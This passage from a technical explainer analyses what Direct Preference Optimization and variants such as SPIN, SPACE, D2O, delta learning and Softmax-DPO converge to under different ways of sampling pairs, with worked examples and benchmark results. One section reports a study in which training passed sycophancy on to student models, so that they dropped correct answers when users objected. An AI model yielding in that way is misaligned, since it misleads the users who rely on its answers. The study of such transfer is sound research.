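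The sampler and the reference model can therefore differ, as they often do when developers reuse public datasets. Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarization model on human comparisons of summaries from a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. They did not repeat the experiment with pairs from their own reference model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the mismatch. Changing the reference model, however, changes the target π*, because π_ref is part of its formula.

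### When the sampler matters again

The argument requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a sampler that covers every relevant response, and a trained model that can represent π*.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference odds must multiply. If D beats E with odds of 2 and E beats F with odds of 2, then D must beat F with odds of 4. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as the condition that, for any three responses D, E and F, the log-odds of D over E, E over F and F over D add up to zero. Judges can break this rule and still rank the responses consistently. If they prefer D to F with odds of only 2, the order is still D, E, F, but no set of rewards produces all three odds, so DPO has to compromise. The learned odds of D over F are close to 2 if most of the data compare D with F, close to 4 if such pairs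 are rare, and 2.55 if all three pairs are equally common. Pooling the judgments of people with different tastes can produce such patterns even if each person follows Bradley-Terry.

Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not this error. They also bound its effect on accuracy, which they define as how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. If the average loss is 0.005 above the lowest value that any predictor of preferences could reach, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that both can fall.

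The condition on labels also assumes there are enough judgments to estimate the odds. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, so the observed win rate is either 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to memorize the pairs can keep lowering its loss by making the rejected responses less likely, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers often prevent this by stopping training early.

A simpler problem arises when some responses are never sampled. If nobody samples C in our example, comparisons of A and B fix the ratio of their probabilities at 5 to 2 but leave C's probability open. The probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.04, 0.86) therefore have the same loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a minimizer can assign any probabilities to unsampled responses, as long as all the probabilities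 sum to one. In a real network, the probabilities of unsampled responses depend on how the network generalizes from the sampled ones. Not every pair has to be compared directly, because enough comparisons of A with B and of B with C also determine the odds between A and C.

### A model that cannot represent the optimum

Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so they can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit rewards, among those the model can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its count in the data. The weights now affect the result, because reducing errors on some pairs increases errors on others.

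Their example has a good, a fair and a poor response, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for good, fair and poor are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can raise the fair response's score only by lowering the good one's by the same amount.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the fair response with the poor one. To predict that fair beats poor, training has to raise θ, which makes the good response less likely. With β = 10, the probability of the fair response rises to 0.367, that of the good response falls to 0.301, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. If nearly all the pairs compare good with fair, θ falls, the good response's probability rises to 0.350, and the average reward increases to 2.02. In both cases, the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the data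 are unlimited, and the reference model covers every response.

The reversal requires very uneven data. In the same example, the sign of θ flips only when pairs of fair and poor are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. If pairs were drawn independently from this reference model, all three kinds would be equally common, and training would move in the right direction. A reversal is more likely with datasets that are filtered or combine several sources.

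Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the data, so that the sum can fit preferences the model can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from replacing the part of the reward that should change the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out ones, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the added numbers also change how training proceeds, so the experiment can't show that poor representation of the reward caused the whole gap.

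### Choosing one pair from a ranking

Many developers sample several responses to a prompt, rank them and keep a single pair. The ranking then influences which responses are paired, so the argument above no longer applies automatically.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Each response has a weight, exp(r). The judge picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. If a, b and c have weights 4, 1 and 2, the ranking a, c, b has probability 4/7 · 2/3 = 8/21. The model assumes Luce's choice axiom, which *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes as the requirement that the choice between two objects isn't affected by the other objects available. So if we decide in advance to compare a and b, the odds that a ranks higher are exactly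 4 to 1, as under Bradley-Terry.

Suppose we instead keep the best and the worst response. We keep a as the positive and b as the negative only when the ranking is a, c, b, which has probability 8/21. The reverse requires the ranking b, c, a, which has probability 1/7 · 2/6 = 1/21. The odds in favor of a are therefore 8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in a direct comparison, because b becomes the positive only if it ranks first and a also loses to c.

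For any three responses with total weight W, the odds of a over b among such pairs are

[w_a · (W − w_b)] / [w_b · (W − w_a)]

DPO therefore learns weights proportional to w/(W − w), the odds of taking first place. In this example, the learned weights have the ratio 40 : 5 : 12 instead of 20 : 5 : 10. Adjusting β can't correct this, because the selection multiplies the three reward differences by different factors, from 1.26 to 1.74.

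If we pair the best response with a random other one, a beats b with probability 4/7 · 1/2 and loses to b with probability 1/7 · 1/2, so the odds are 4. With K responses, the random choice multiplies both probabilities by 1/(K − 1). This factor and the total weight cancel in the ratio, so we still get the Bradley-Terry odds for any K.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of a over b | a over c | c over b |
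|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Best with a random other | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Best with worst | 8 | 3.33 | 2.4 |
| Best with second | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 |

Statisticians call this practice rank-breaking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, set out the general rule, which Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved earlier. If we compare the response in some position with one ranked below it, we must compare it with every response ranked below it, all weighted equally. Keeping all the pairs satisfies this rule, and pairing the best response with a random other response satisfies it on average, but pairing the best with the worst breaks it. According to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), keeping all the pairs is also about as accurate as fitting the full ranking.

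Keeping the top two responses makes the rewards look too similar, which is the opposite of the error from keeping the best and the worst. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017), three items have weights of 14, 5 and 1. The odds of the strongest item over the weakest should be 14, but among top-two pairs they are 3.2. The paper also shows that picking the two positions uniformly at random introduces no bias.

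In the three-answer example, the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If every ranking contains each answer once, DPO reaches 0.35, 0.13 and 0.51 when we keep the best and worst answers, and 0.53, 0.25 and 0.22 when we keep the top two. With larger pools of candidates, the distortion depends on which other responses were in the ranking, so the sampling distribution affects the optimum again.

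Making a new comparison after selection solves the problem. Kim and colleagues describe a procedure that selects the best of K responses, pairs it with an independently drawn one, and then draws a new Bradley-Terry label for the pair. The selected response can lose this comparison, so the selection changes only how often responses are compared with each other.

A reward model with fixed scores needs a further adjustment, because if the higher-scoring response always wins, its odds of winning are infinite and the labels don't follow Bradley-Terry. Shi and colleagues instead train on both possible results of each comparison, weighted by the probabilities that Bradley-Terry gives for the difference in scores. These soft labels give the correct odds for any pair, however it was selected.

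### What the sampler still controls

Even when all the conditions hold, the sampler determines how quickly and accurately training finds the optimum. Kim and colleagues calculate the effect of one small gradient step when each response has its own score. The change in a response's implicit reward is proportional to how often the response appears, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and its predicted win rate. A rare response's implicit reward therefore changes slowly, even if the model badly underrates the response. In our example, the first step raises C's implicit reward 2.5 times as much with uniform sampling as with pairs from Q.

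The sampler also affects how much the result varies when data is limited. The table shows how often the answers are paired with each other when we draw both independently from the same distribution. The last column gives the large-sample variance of the estimated log-odds of C over A, multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Source of both answers | A meets B | A meets C | B meets C | Same answer twice | Variance × number of pairs |
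|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model Q | 36% | 12% | 6% | 46% | 35.1 |
| Uniform | 22% | 22% | 22% | 33% | 17.1 |
| Target P | 20% | 30% | 12% | 38% | 15.6 |

With unlimited data, all three samplers lead to probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. But pairs from Q rarely include C, and nearly half of them contain the same answer twice, so the model learns nothing from them. Estimating C's advantage over A equally well takes about twice as many pairs from Q as from the uniform distribution.

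Including the best of many responses can make a pair more or less informative, depending on how well the model already performs. Kim and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a response is a number drawn from a bell curve and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. When the target is three standard deviations from the curve's centre, pairing the best of many responses with an ordinary one gives about five times as much information as pairing two ordinary responses. When the curve is centred near the target, the best response is close to the average one, and the same pairing gives at least a quarter less information than two ordinary responses.

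Shi and colleagues study how fast DPO converges. They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate score for each response. They prove that with uniform sampling, the implicit reward difference of every pair is within 0.588^T of the true difference after T steps. They also construct a sampler whose error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the first bound is 0.07 and the second is about 0.0000002.

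The faster sampler compensates for the flattening of σ. A DPO step responds to errors in predicted win rates, and when one response is much better than the other, a large error in reward changes the win rate only slightly. To cancel this, pairs with a reward difference of d should appear in proportion to 2 + e^d + e^(−d), the reciprocal of σ's slope at d. Uniform sampling provides the constant 2. For the other two terms, the sampler draws one response in proportion to exp(r) and the other in proportion to exp(−r). The true reward is unknown, so the practical version uses the model's implicit reward.

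These rates hold only with exact gradients, which require a sum over all responses. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error of the mixed samplers shrinks at a steady rate until it is comparable to the noise. They leave open whether uniform sampling is worse in that case.

### Online DPO

Online DPO samples new pairs from the current model during training, has a judge compare them, and applies the same loss. As long as the reference model stays frozen and the conditions above hold, the optimum is still π*. The weights w now change during training, but at π* the average gradient from every pair is zero, whatever the weights are. Training can't settle at any other model, because that model would have to minimize the loss for the weights at that moment, and only π* does.

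Some versions also replace the reference model with the latest trained model after each round, which changes the target. Each complete round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so t rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β/t. In the three-answer example, C's probability is 0.3 after one round, 0.62 after two and 0.99 after five. In Kim and colleagues' bell-curve model, the spread of the responses shrinks towards zero. Replacing the reference model in this way gradually removes the KL penalty that was meant to protect the model from errors in the reward, though this may be acceptable if the reward is accurate and only the best answer matters.

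With a frozen reference, fresh pairs usually reduce the variance where it matters most. As the model in our example approaches P, it produces pairs like those in the last row of the table, and it needs fewer than half as many comparisons as with pairs from Q. Shi and colleagues give a more general reason to sample this way. They show that the model falls short of the best achievable objective by at most its average error in reward differences, over pairs with one response from π* and one from the current model, so errors on responses that neither would produce hardly matter.

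But a response whose probability has fallen close to zero is rarely sampled, so the judge can rarely correct a mistake about it. A model that gives almost all its probability to one answer also learns little from its own samples. If it gives C a probability of 0.99, about 98% of the pairs contain C twice.

Shi and colleagues compared samplers on two sets of prompts, using a reward model to supply soft labels. Their own sampler combines two kinds of pairs. In the first, both responses come from the current model. In the second, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates what training has changed, and the other comes from a blend of the current and reference models. They implement the second kind by mixing the two models' token scores. The table shows how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the reference model's on test prompts after three rounds,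 averaged over three runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Soft labels satisfy Bradley-Terry by construction, so in theory all four samplers have the same optimum. The differences must come from limited training, poor coverage or limited capacity. Most of the improvement came from switching to the current model's responses. The mixture added 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF but only 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where individual runs varied by more than that. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on independent benchmarks.

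Kim and colleagues ran a related experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the first model on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For the second, they replaced each chosen response with the one a reward model scored highest among several samples from the reference model. For the third, they did the same with samples from the second model. Against the first model, the second won 52.7% of comparisons and the third won 58.6%. Because the chosen responses changed, these gains may reflect a change in the target as well as better sampling.

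## Self-play fine-tuning: human-written answers against the model's own

Judged pairs need no correction for the sampling distribution. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) construct pairs without a judge. Their method, SPIN, starts from a dataset of prompts with good answers. The dataset's answer is always the positive, and the model's own answer to the same prompt is the negative. SPIN trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

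### One round of SPIN

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. They had it answer 50,000 prompts sampled from that dataset. For a question about how people in Southampton commute, the dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and suggests buses. The model's answer gives exact but made-up percentages for cars, bikes and walking.

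They then trained a copy of the model for two passes over the pairs, with the original frozen as the reference model. The trained copy replaced the original, generated new negatives and became the reference for the next round. The method is meant for human-written answers, but OpenAI models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so P in this experiment is the distribution of those models' answers.

### What constructed pairs converge to

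Suppose the positive comes from P and the negative, independently, from Q. As with the ranking objective, when answers a and b meet, the odds that a is the positive are P(a) · Q(b) to P(b) · Q(a), or

[P(a)/Q(a)] / [P(b)/Q(b)]

These are Bradley-Terry odds with a reward of log(P/Q). Nobody compared the answers, yet the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO fits the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref) to log(P/Q), up to a constant for each prompt, so its optimum is

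π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)]^(1/β)

Unlike with judged pairs, Q stays in the formula, as it did in word2vec.

If Q = π_ref and β = 1, Q cancels and the optimum is P. The loss is then the ranking objective with one negative, which Ma and Collins proved consistent, with log π_θ as the score and the subtraction of log π_ref as the logQ correction. Both conditions are needed to recover every possible P. If β = 1 but the negatives come from another source, the optimum is proportional to P · π_ref/Q, the same error that a wrong estimate of Q causes in a video recommender. If β differs from 1, it rescales both the score and the correction, and the optimum is no longer P even when Q = π_ref.

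In the three-answer example, with Q as both the reference model and the source of negatives, one fully trained round gives these results:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.282 | 0.127 |
| 1 (equals target P) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.092 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | 0.99998 |

Setting β to 0.1, as is common in DPO, raises C's threefold advantage in P/Q to the tenth power, so the model answers C almost every time. When pairs are judged, developers can choose β according to how far they want the model to move for a given reward. But with constructed pairs the reward is log(P/Q) regardless of what the developers intended, and the model's distribution matches P only when β = 1.

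### SPIN's theorem and repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues proved the same formula for their case, where the previous model is both Q and π_ref. They also proved that a model that already matches P will keep matching it for any β. They conclude from these results that the process naturally converges to P. But the second proof only covers a model that already matches P, and whether a model reaches P depends on β.

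Taking logarithms of the formula shows that each fully trained round multiplies the gap between log P and the log of the model's probabilities by 1 − 1/β (ignoring constants that cancel in the softmax). The gap shrinks only if β is above 0.5.

With β = 5, the multiplier is 0.8, and C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.127, 0.153 and 0.177. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is −1, so the model alternates forever between (0.287, 0.092, 0.621) and the original Q. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is −9, and nearly all the probability goes to C in the first round, to B in the second and back to C in the third.

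Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's negatives, so half the negatives came from an older model and Q no longer equalled π_ref. Even with β = 1, the model in our example would reach P exactly in the first round, but the older negatives would move it to (0.427, 0.150, 0.423) in the second.

### Why short training can hide the problem

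Real SPIN runs don't collapse onto one answer, probably because they stop long before the optimum. At the start of a round, the trained model equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero. The negatives come from the model itself, so their term in the gradient averages to zero. The average gradient is then exactly β/2 times that of supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum-likelihood training on the dataset's answers. The first step therefore points towards P for any β.

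In the three-answer example with β = 0.1 and small steps, the model passes through about (0.47, 0.23, 0.30), which is close to the target. But there it predicts that C beats A in only 53% of comparisons between them, while C wins 78% in the data. The upward push on C is still almost nine tenths as strong as at the start. Training therefore looks successful if it stops at this point, but continuing it keeps shifting probability towards C.

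New rounds can also correct an overshoot. If C has become more common in the model's answers than in the data, it appears more often as a negative than as a positive in the next round, and training makes it less common again. If each round is short enough that the model moves only part of the way to that round's optimum, the model can settle near P even though each optimum is far from P.

### SPIN's results by round

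The table shows scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, including school mathematics (GSM8K) and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.80 |
| Round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 62.12 |
| Round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 62.97 |
| Round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 63.16 |
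| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.23 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 61.31 |

Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β fifty-fold for the final one. Either change would make the later gains smaller, so the shrinking gains may not be a sign that the model was reaching a limit, which is how the team read them. Benchmark scores also don't measure how close the model is to P.

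It is less clear why SPIN improved the model when more supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset made it worse. The two methods start in the same direction on average, so the difference must come from later steps or other training settings. Perhaps going past P helps because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the dataset's answers from the model's own. When Chen and colleagues ran more passes in the first round, the scores levelled off instead of falling, so any overshoot did no visible harm on these benchmarks.

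### Self-play with a coefficient of one

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces SPIN's loss with the binary objective of noise-contrastive estimation. The previous model supplies the noise, and the classifier's score is log(π_θ/π_ref) with a coefficient of 1. The optimum of a single round is therefore P, for any number of negatives per positive.

They compared the two methods over five rounds, starting from Mistral-7B and averaging ten benchmarks:

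| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

Wang and colleagues blame SPIN's decline on its objective, which they say becomes constant once the generated answers resemble the real ones, so that every model has the same loss. That would be true if the two answers in each pair were identical. But if they are drawn independently from the same distribution, some pairs contain different answers. Each answer is then equally likely to be the positive, so the logistic loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are equal, and P remains the only optimum.

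Another possible explanation is a small β, which makes each round aim past P. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the other change, in which SPACE classifies each answer on its own instead of comparing two.

With three negatives per positive instead of one, SPACE's first-round average rose from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both settings scored 51.83. Seven negatives gave 51.75. These results are consistent with extra negatives reducing noise and leaving the optimum unchanged.

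A later method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that under SPIN, the dataset's answers can have higher implicit rewards than the generated ones and still be less probable. They treat this as a mismatch between training and generation, but it can happen in a model that matches P perfectly. In our example, the average log-probability under P is −1.030 for answers drawn from P and −1.019 for answers drawn from Q. The second is higher because Q often produces the common answer A.

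T-SPIN has no reference model, so it loses the logQ correction. It trains the model to rank the dataset's answers above the current model's, and the current model's above the original model's. If the current model already equals P in our example and the original was Q, both comparisons lower A's probability and move the model away from the target. T-SPIN nevertheless did better than SPIN on benchmarks.

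### Generated answers against harmful ones

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) reverses the roles, using the model's own answers as positives and human-labelled harmful answers as negatives. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, developed it because many "chosen" answers in safety datasets are themselves toxic. For each harmful answer y⁻, they sample K answers from the model and minimize

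−log σ( (β/K) · Σᵢ log[π_θ(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ)] − α · log[π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

In the experiments, K was 11, and α and β were both 0.1.

With K = 1 and α = β, these are constructed pairs. If the positives come from the reference model and the negatives from a distribution H of harmful answers, the optimum is π_ref · (π_ref/H)^(1/β), so training moves the model away from H. If H contains only harmful answers, the loss tends to its minimum as their probability tends to zero, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the harmless answers. The objective doesn't by itself preserve the model's original balance between harmless answers, so the final balance depends on the path training takes.

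Using more positives changes the optimum, because D2O averages their implicit rewards inside σ. In our example, suppose positives come from P and negatives from Q, with Q as the reference and α = β = 1. One positive per negative recovers P, but as K grows, the optimum moves to about (0.12, 0.05, 0.83). More samples reduce the noise, as Duan and colleagues intended, but also make the loss more extreme.

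Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 14,000 prompts. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | n/a |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, generated answers over harmful ones | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
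| D2O, same data | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO on the same data but also reduced helpfulness somewhat, which fits a more extreme objective. The source of the positives mattered even more. Duan and colleagues generated them by prompting the model with moral instructions, and without those instructions harmfulness fell only to 1.09.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

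Some developers now build pairs by taking every positive from a stronger model and every negative from a weaker one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. This matched the 63.0 from training on much stronger models' answers judged by GPT-4o, even though the 3B model that supplied the positives scored only 57.5.

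A student can outperform the model that supplied its positives because the optimum is π_ref · (p_strong/p_weak)^(1/β). This formula starts from the student's own distribution and gives more weight to answers that the stronger model produces more often than the weaker one. With supervised fine-tuning, the optimum would be p_strong. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning a released model on Qwen3 32B's answers hurt performance, while DPO with the same kind of answers as positives and worse ones as negatives gave a useful signal.

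The amplification does not naturally stop at the level found in either source. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, every positive had three bold section headings and every negative had two. Training on these pairs raised the model's average from 5.9 headings to 81.1, whereas fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered it from 5.9 to 4.4. Here P/Q is infinite for three headings, zero for two and undefined for 81, so the model must have extrapolated from "more" to "many more".

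The ratio also reflects differences that nobody intended to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B, which generated the positives in Olmo 3's data, did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which generated the negatives. Training on these pairs raised the student's rate from about 12% to 35%, while training with the labels swapped reduced it to 0.6%. Yet almost none of the training examples showed a user disputing a fact, and none showed the model giving in.

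Blank and colleagues note that log(p_strong/p_weak) is the reward that best fits such labels. They approximated it by the log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates, which accounted for 76% of the variation among the students they trained. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this correlation could partly reflect model size, but the swapped labels are direct evidence that the ratio matters. Fine-tuning on the positives alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

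The student can pick up style in the same way. Suppose the stronger model uses a heading in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, so the odds of a heading differ by a factor of 9.3. If headings are the only difference between their answers, the optimum of the ordinary DPO loss multiplies the student's odds of using a heading by 9.3 when β = 1, but by about five billion when β = 0.1.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a classifier using only such a feature picks out the positive with accuracy ½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3|, or 75%, however large the dataset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from several fixed pairs of models, and its average score fell by 0.14 points. The original dataset, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised the score by 4.80 points. This contradicts Geng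 and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of data work equally well, though the studies used different students and source models. The size of the gap between two models is evidently not enough to predict the result, since Geng and colleagues also found that training a student to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse.

### Estimating the density ratio directly

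Instead of hoping that DPO's implicit reward gives the right ratio, one can design the loss around the ratio. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference model writes answers and people label each one good or bad. If a share t of the answers is good, then

π_ref = t · p⁺ + (1 − t) · p⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of good and bad answers. Their goal is for the model to match p⁺. They solve this equation for p⁻/p⁺, put π_θ in place of p⁺, and train the resulting expression to tell good answers from bad ones. The classifier is right only when π_θ = p⁺, with no assumption about how people choose between answers.

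Suppose in our example that p⁺ is the target P, the reference model is Q, and t = 0.2. The bad answers then have the distribution (0.625, 0.325, 0.05). Higuchi and Suzuki's loss reaches P, which is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). DPO with good answers as positives and bad ones as negatives reaches (0.38, 0.15, 0.47) even with β = 1, because the negatives come from p⁻ rather than the reference model. Using unlabelled answers from the reference model as negatives would fix this.

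However, matching p⁺ is a modest goal. In this example, people reject A five times out of six, but A still makes up half of the good answers because the reference model generates it so often. A model that matches p⁺ will therefore still give A half the time.

The guarantee also doesn't fully cover the method Higuchi and Suzuki ran. Gradient spikes made training unstable, so they passed each term of the loss through another function, which can move the optimum. A penalty for diverging from the reference model also moves it. They tested the method on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many other models, so the reference model is not the assumed mixture. With these changes, the method performed about as well as DPO or slightly better on five benchmarks.

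The instability arises because p⁺/p⁻ has no upper limit when some kind of answer rarely appears among the bad ones. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) instead compares p⁺ with a mixture of p⁺ and p⁻. If good answers make up a share a of the mixture, the ratio can't exceed 1/a. In our example, p⁺/p⁻ is 6 for C, and it would grow without limit as rejections of C approached zero. With a = 0.2, the new ratio for C is 3 and can't exceed 5. The mixture is also the reference model, so the new ratio is again P/Q, as in SPIN's pairs.

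## Softmax-DPO: a language model used as a recommender

SPIN takes its negatives from the model's own answers, but when a language model is used as a recommender, the negatives are usually random items. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced a loss for this setting, Softmax-DPO (S-DPO), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*.

The prompt lists the titles of items that a user has watched, read or listened to, and then a list of candidates. The model outputs the title of the candidate it predicts the user will choose next. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to write the title of the item the user chose. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model, and S-DPO then trains the model to prefer the chosen item to several random ones from the candidate list.

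### The loss and its gradient

Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward, β · log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. For a chosen item y⁺ and K random items y₁, …, y_K,

loss = −log [ exp(r̂(y⁺)) / (exp(r̂(y⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(r̂(yᵢ))) ]

With K = 1, this is the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues derive it from the Plackett-Luce model, assuming that the user ranks the chosen item above all the sampled ones. Because the order of the sampled items is unknown, Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of every ranking that starts with y⁺. The probabilities of the possible orders of the sampled items sum to one, which leaves exp(r(y⁺)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K + 1 items. Replacing r with the implicit reward gives the Softmax-DPO loss.

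Let p⁺ be the fraction inside the logarithm. The gradient is

∇loss = −β · (1 − p⁺) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺) − Σᵢ ωᵢ ∇log π_θ(yᵢ)], where ωᵢ = exp(r̂(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(yⱼ))

The factor 1 − p⁺ shrinks as the model learns to pick out the chosen item. The weights ωᵢ add up to one and divide the downward push among the negatives. If one of three negatives has an implicit reward of 2 and the others have 0, the first receives 79% of the push. Chen and colleagues consider this focus on hard negatives, which the model is most likely to confuse with the positive, a main advantage of the loss.

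### The user never compared these items

The derivation treats the data as a choice among K + 1 items, but the user never saw the random items next to the chosen one. These are constructed pairs, extended to several negatives. With P as the user's choice distribution and Q as the source of the random items, the optimum for any K is the same as SPIN's, π_ref · (P/Q)^(1/β), up to normalization. *SPRec* (2024) derives this formula for recommenders and notes that their negatives are usually uniform. Q then cancels, leaving

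π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(y | x)^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues set β to 1, so the optimum is the product of the reference model's probabilities and the user's. But the reference model has already learned from the same users' choices during fine-tuning, so the product counts their preferences twice.

These are the optima for the three-answer example with uniform negatives:

| Reference model's probabilities | β | A | B | C |
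|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target P, for comparison | n/a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.154 | 0.077 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Equal to P | 1 | 0.658 | 0.105 | 0.237 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the reference model underrates C, giving it 0.1 instead of 0.3, and training lowers that further to 0.077. In the fourth row, the reference model is already perfect and training moves it away from the target. (SPIN, by contrast, leaves a perfect model alone.)

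Using every wrong candidate on the list as a negative would give the exact softmax over the list, which has the same optimum, so sampling isn't the cause.

### When the product is the right answer

If the user picks from the full list with probability P proportional to exp(r), then r equals log P up to a constant. Adding a uniformly chosen set of alternatives leaves the odds between any two items unchanged, so the Plackett-Luce formula holds even though the user never saw that set. With this reward, π_ref · P^(1/β) exactly solves the usual objective of maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

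S-DPO therefore reaches its intended optimum if the developers want log P as the reward and want to stay close to the reference model for its own sake. Staying close makes sense when the reference model contributes something that the choices don't, such as general knowledge about films, but less sense when it is an earlier estimate of the same P. Chen and colleagues point out that the implicit reward measures absolute preference when the reference model is roughly uniform, but their reference model has been fine-tuned on recommendations.

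The distinction matters if an application uses the probabilities, for instance to vary its recommendations by sampling or to combine them with other scores, but it may not matter for a ranking. Squaring every probability in P leaves the order unchanged, so a test that checks only the order can't detect the change. With the imperfect reference model in our example, B and C swap places but A stays first, so a test that checks only the top recommendation would miss the swap.

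A smaller β makes the probabilities worse but can improve the ranking, because it gives P more weight relative to the reference model. In the example, C moves back above B once β falls below about 0.37. *SPRec* warns that as β approaches zero, the model recommends only the most popular items.

### The score that would recover P

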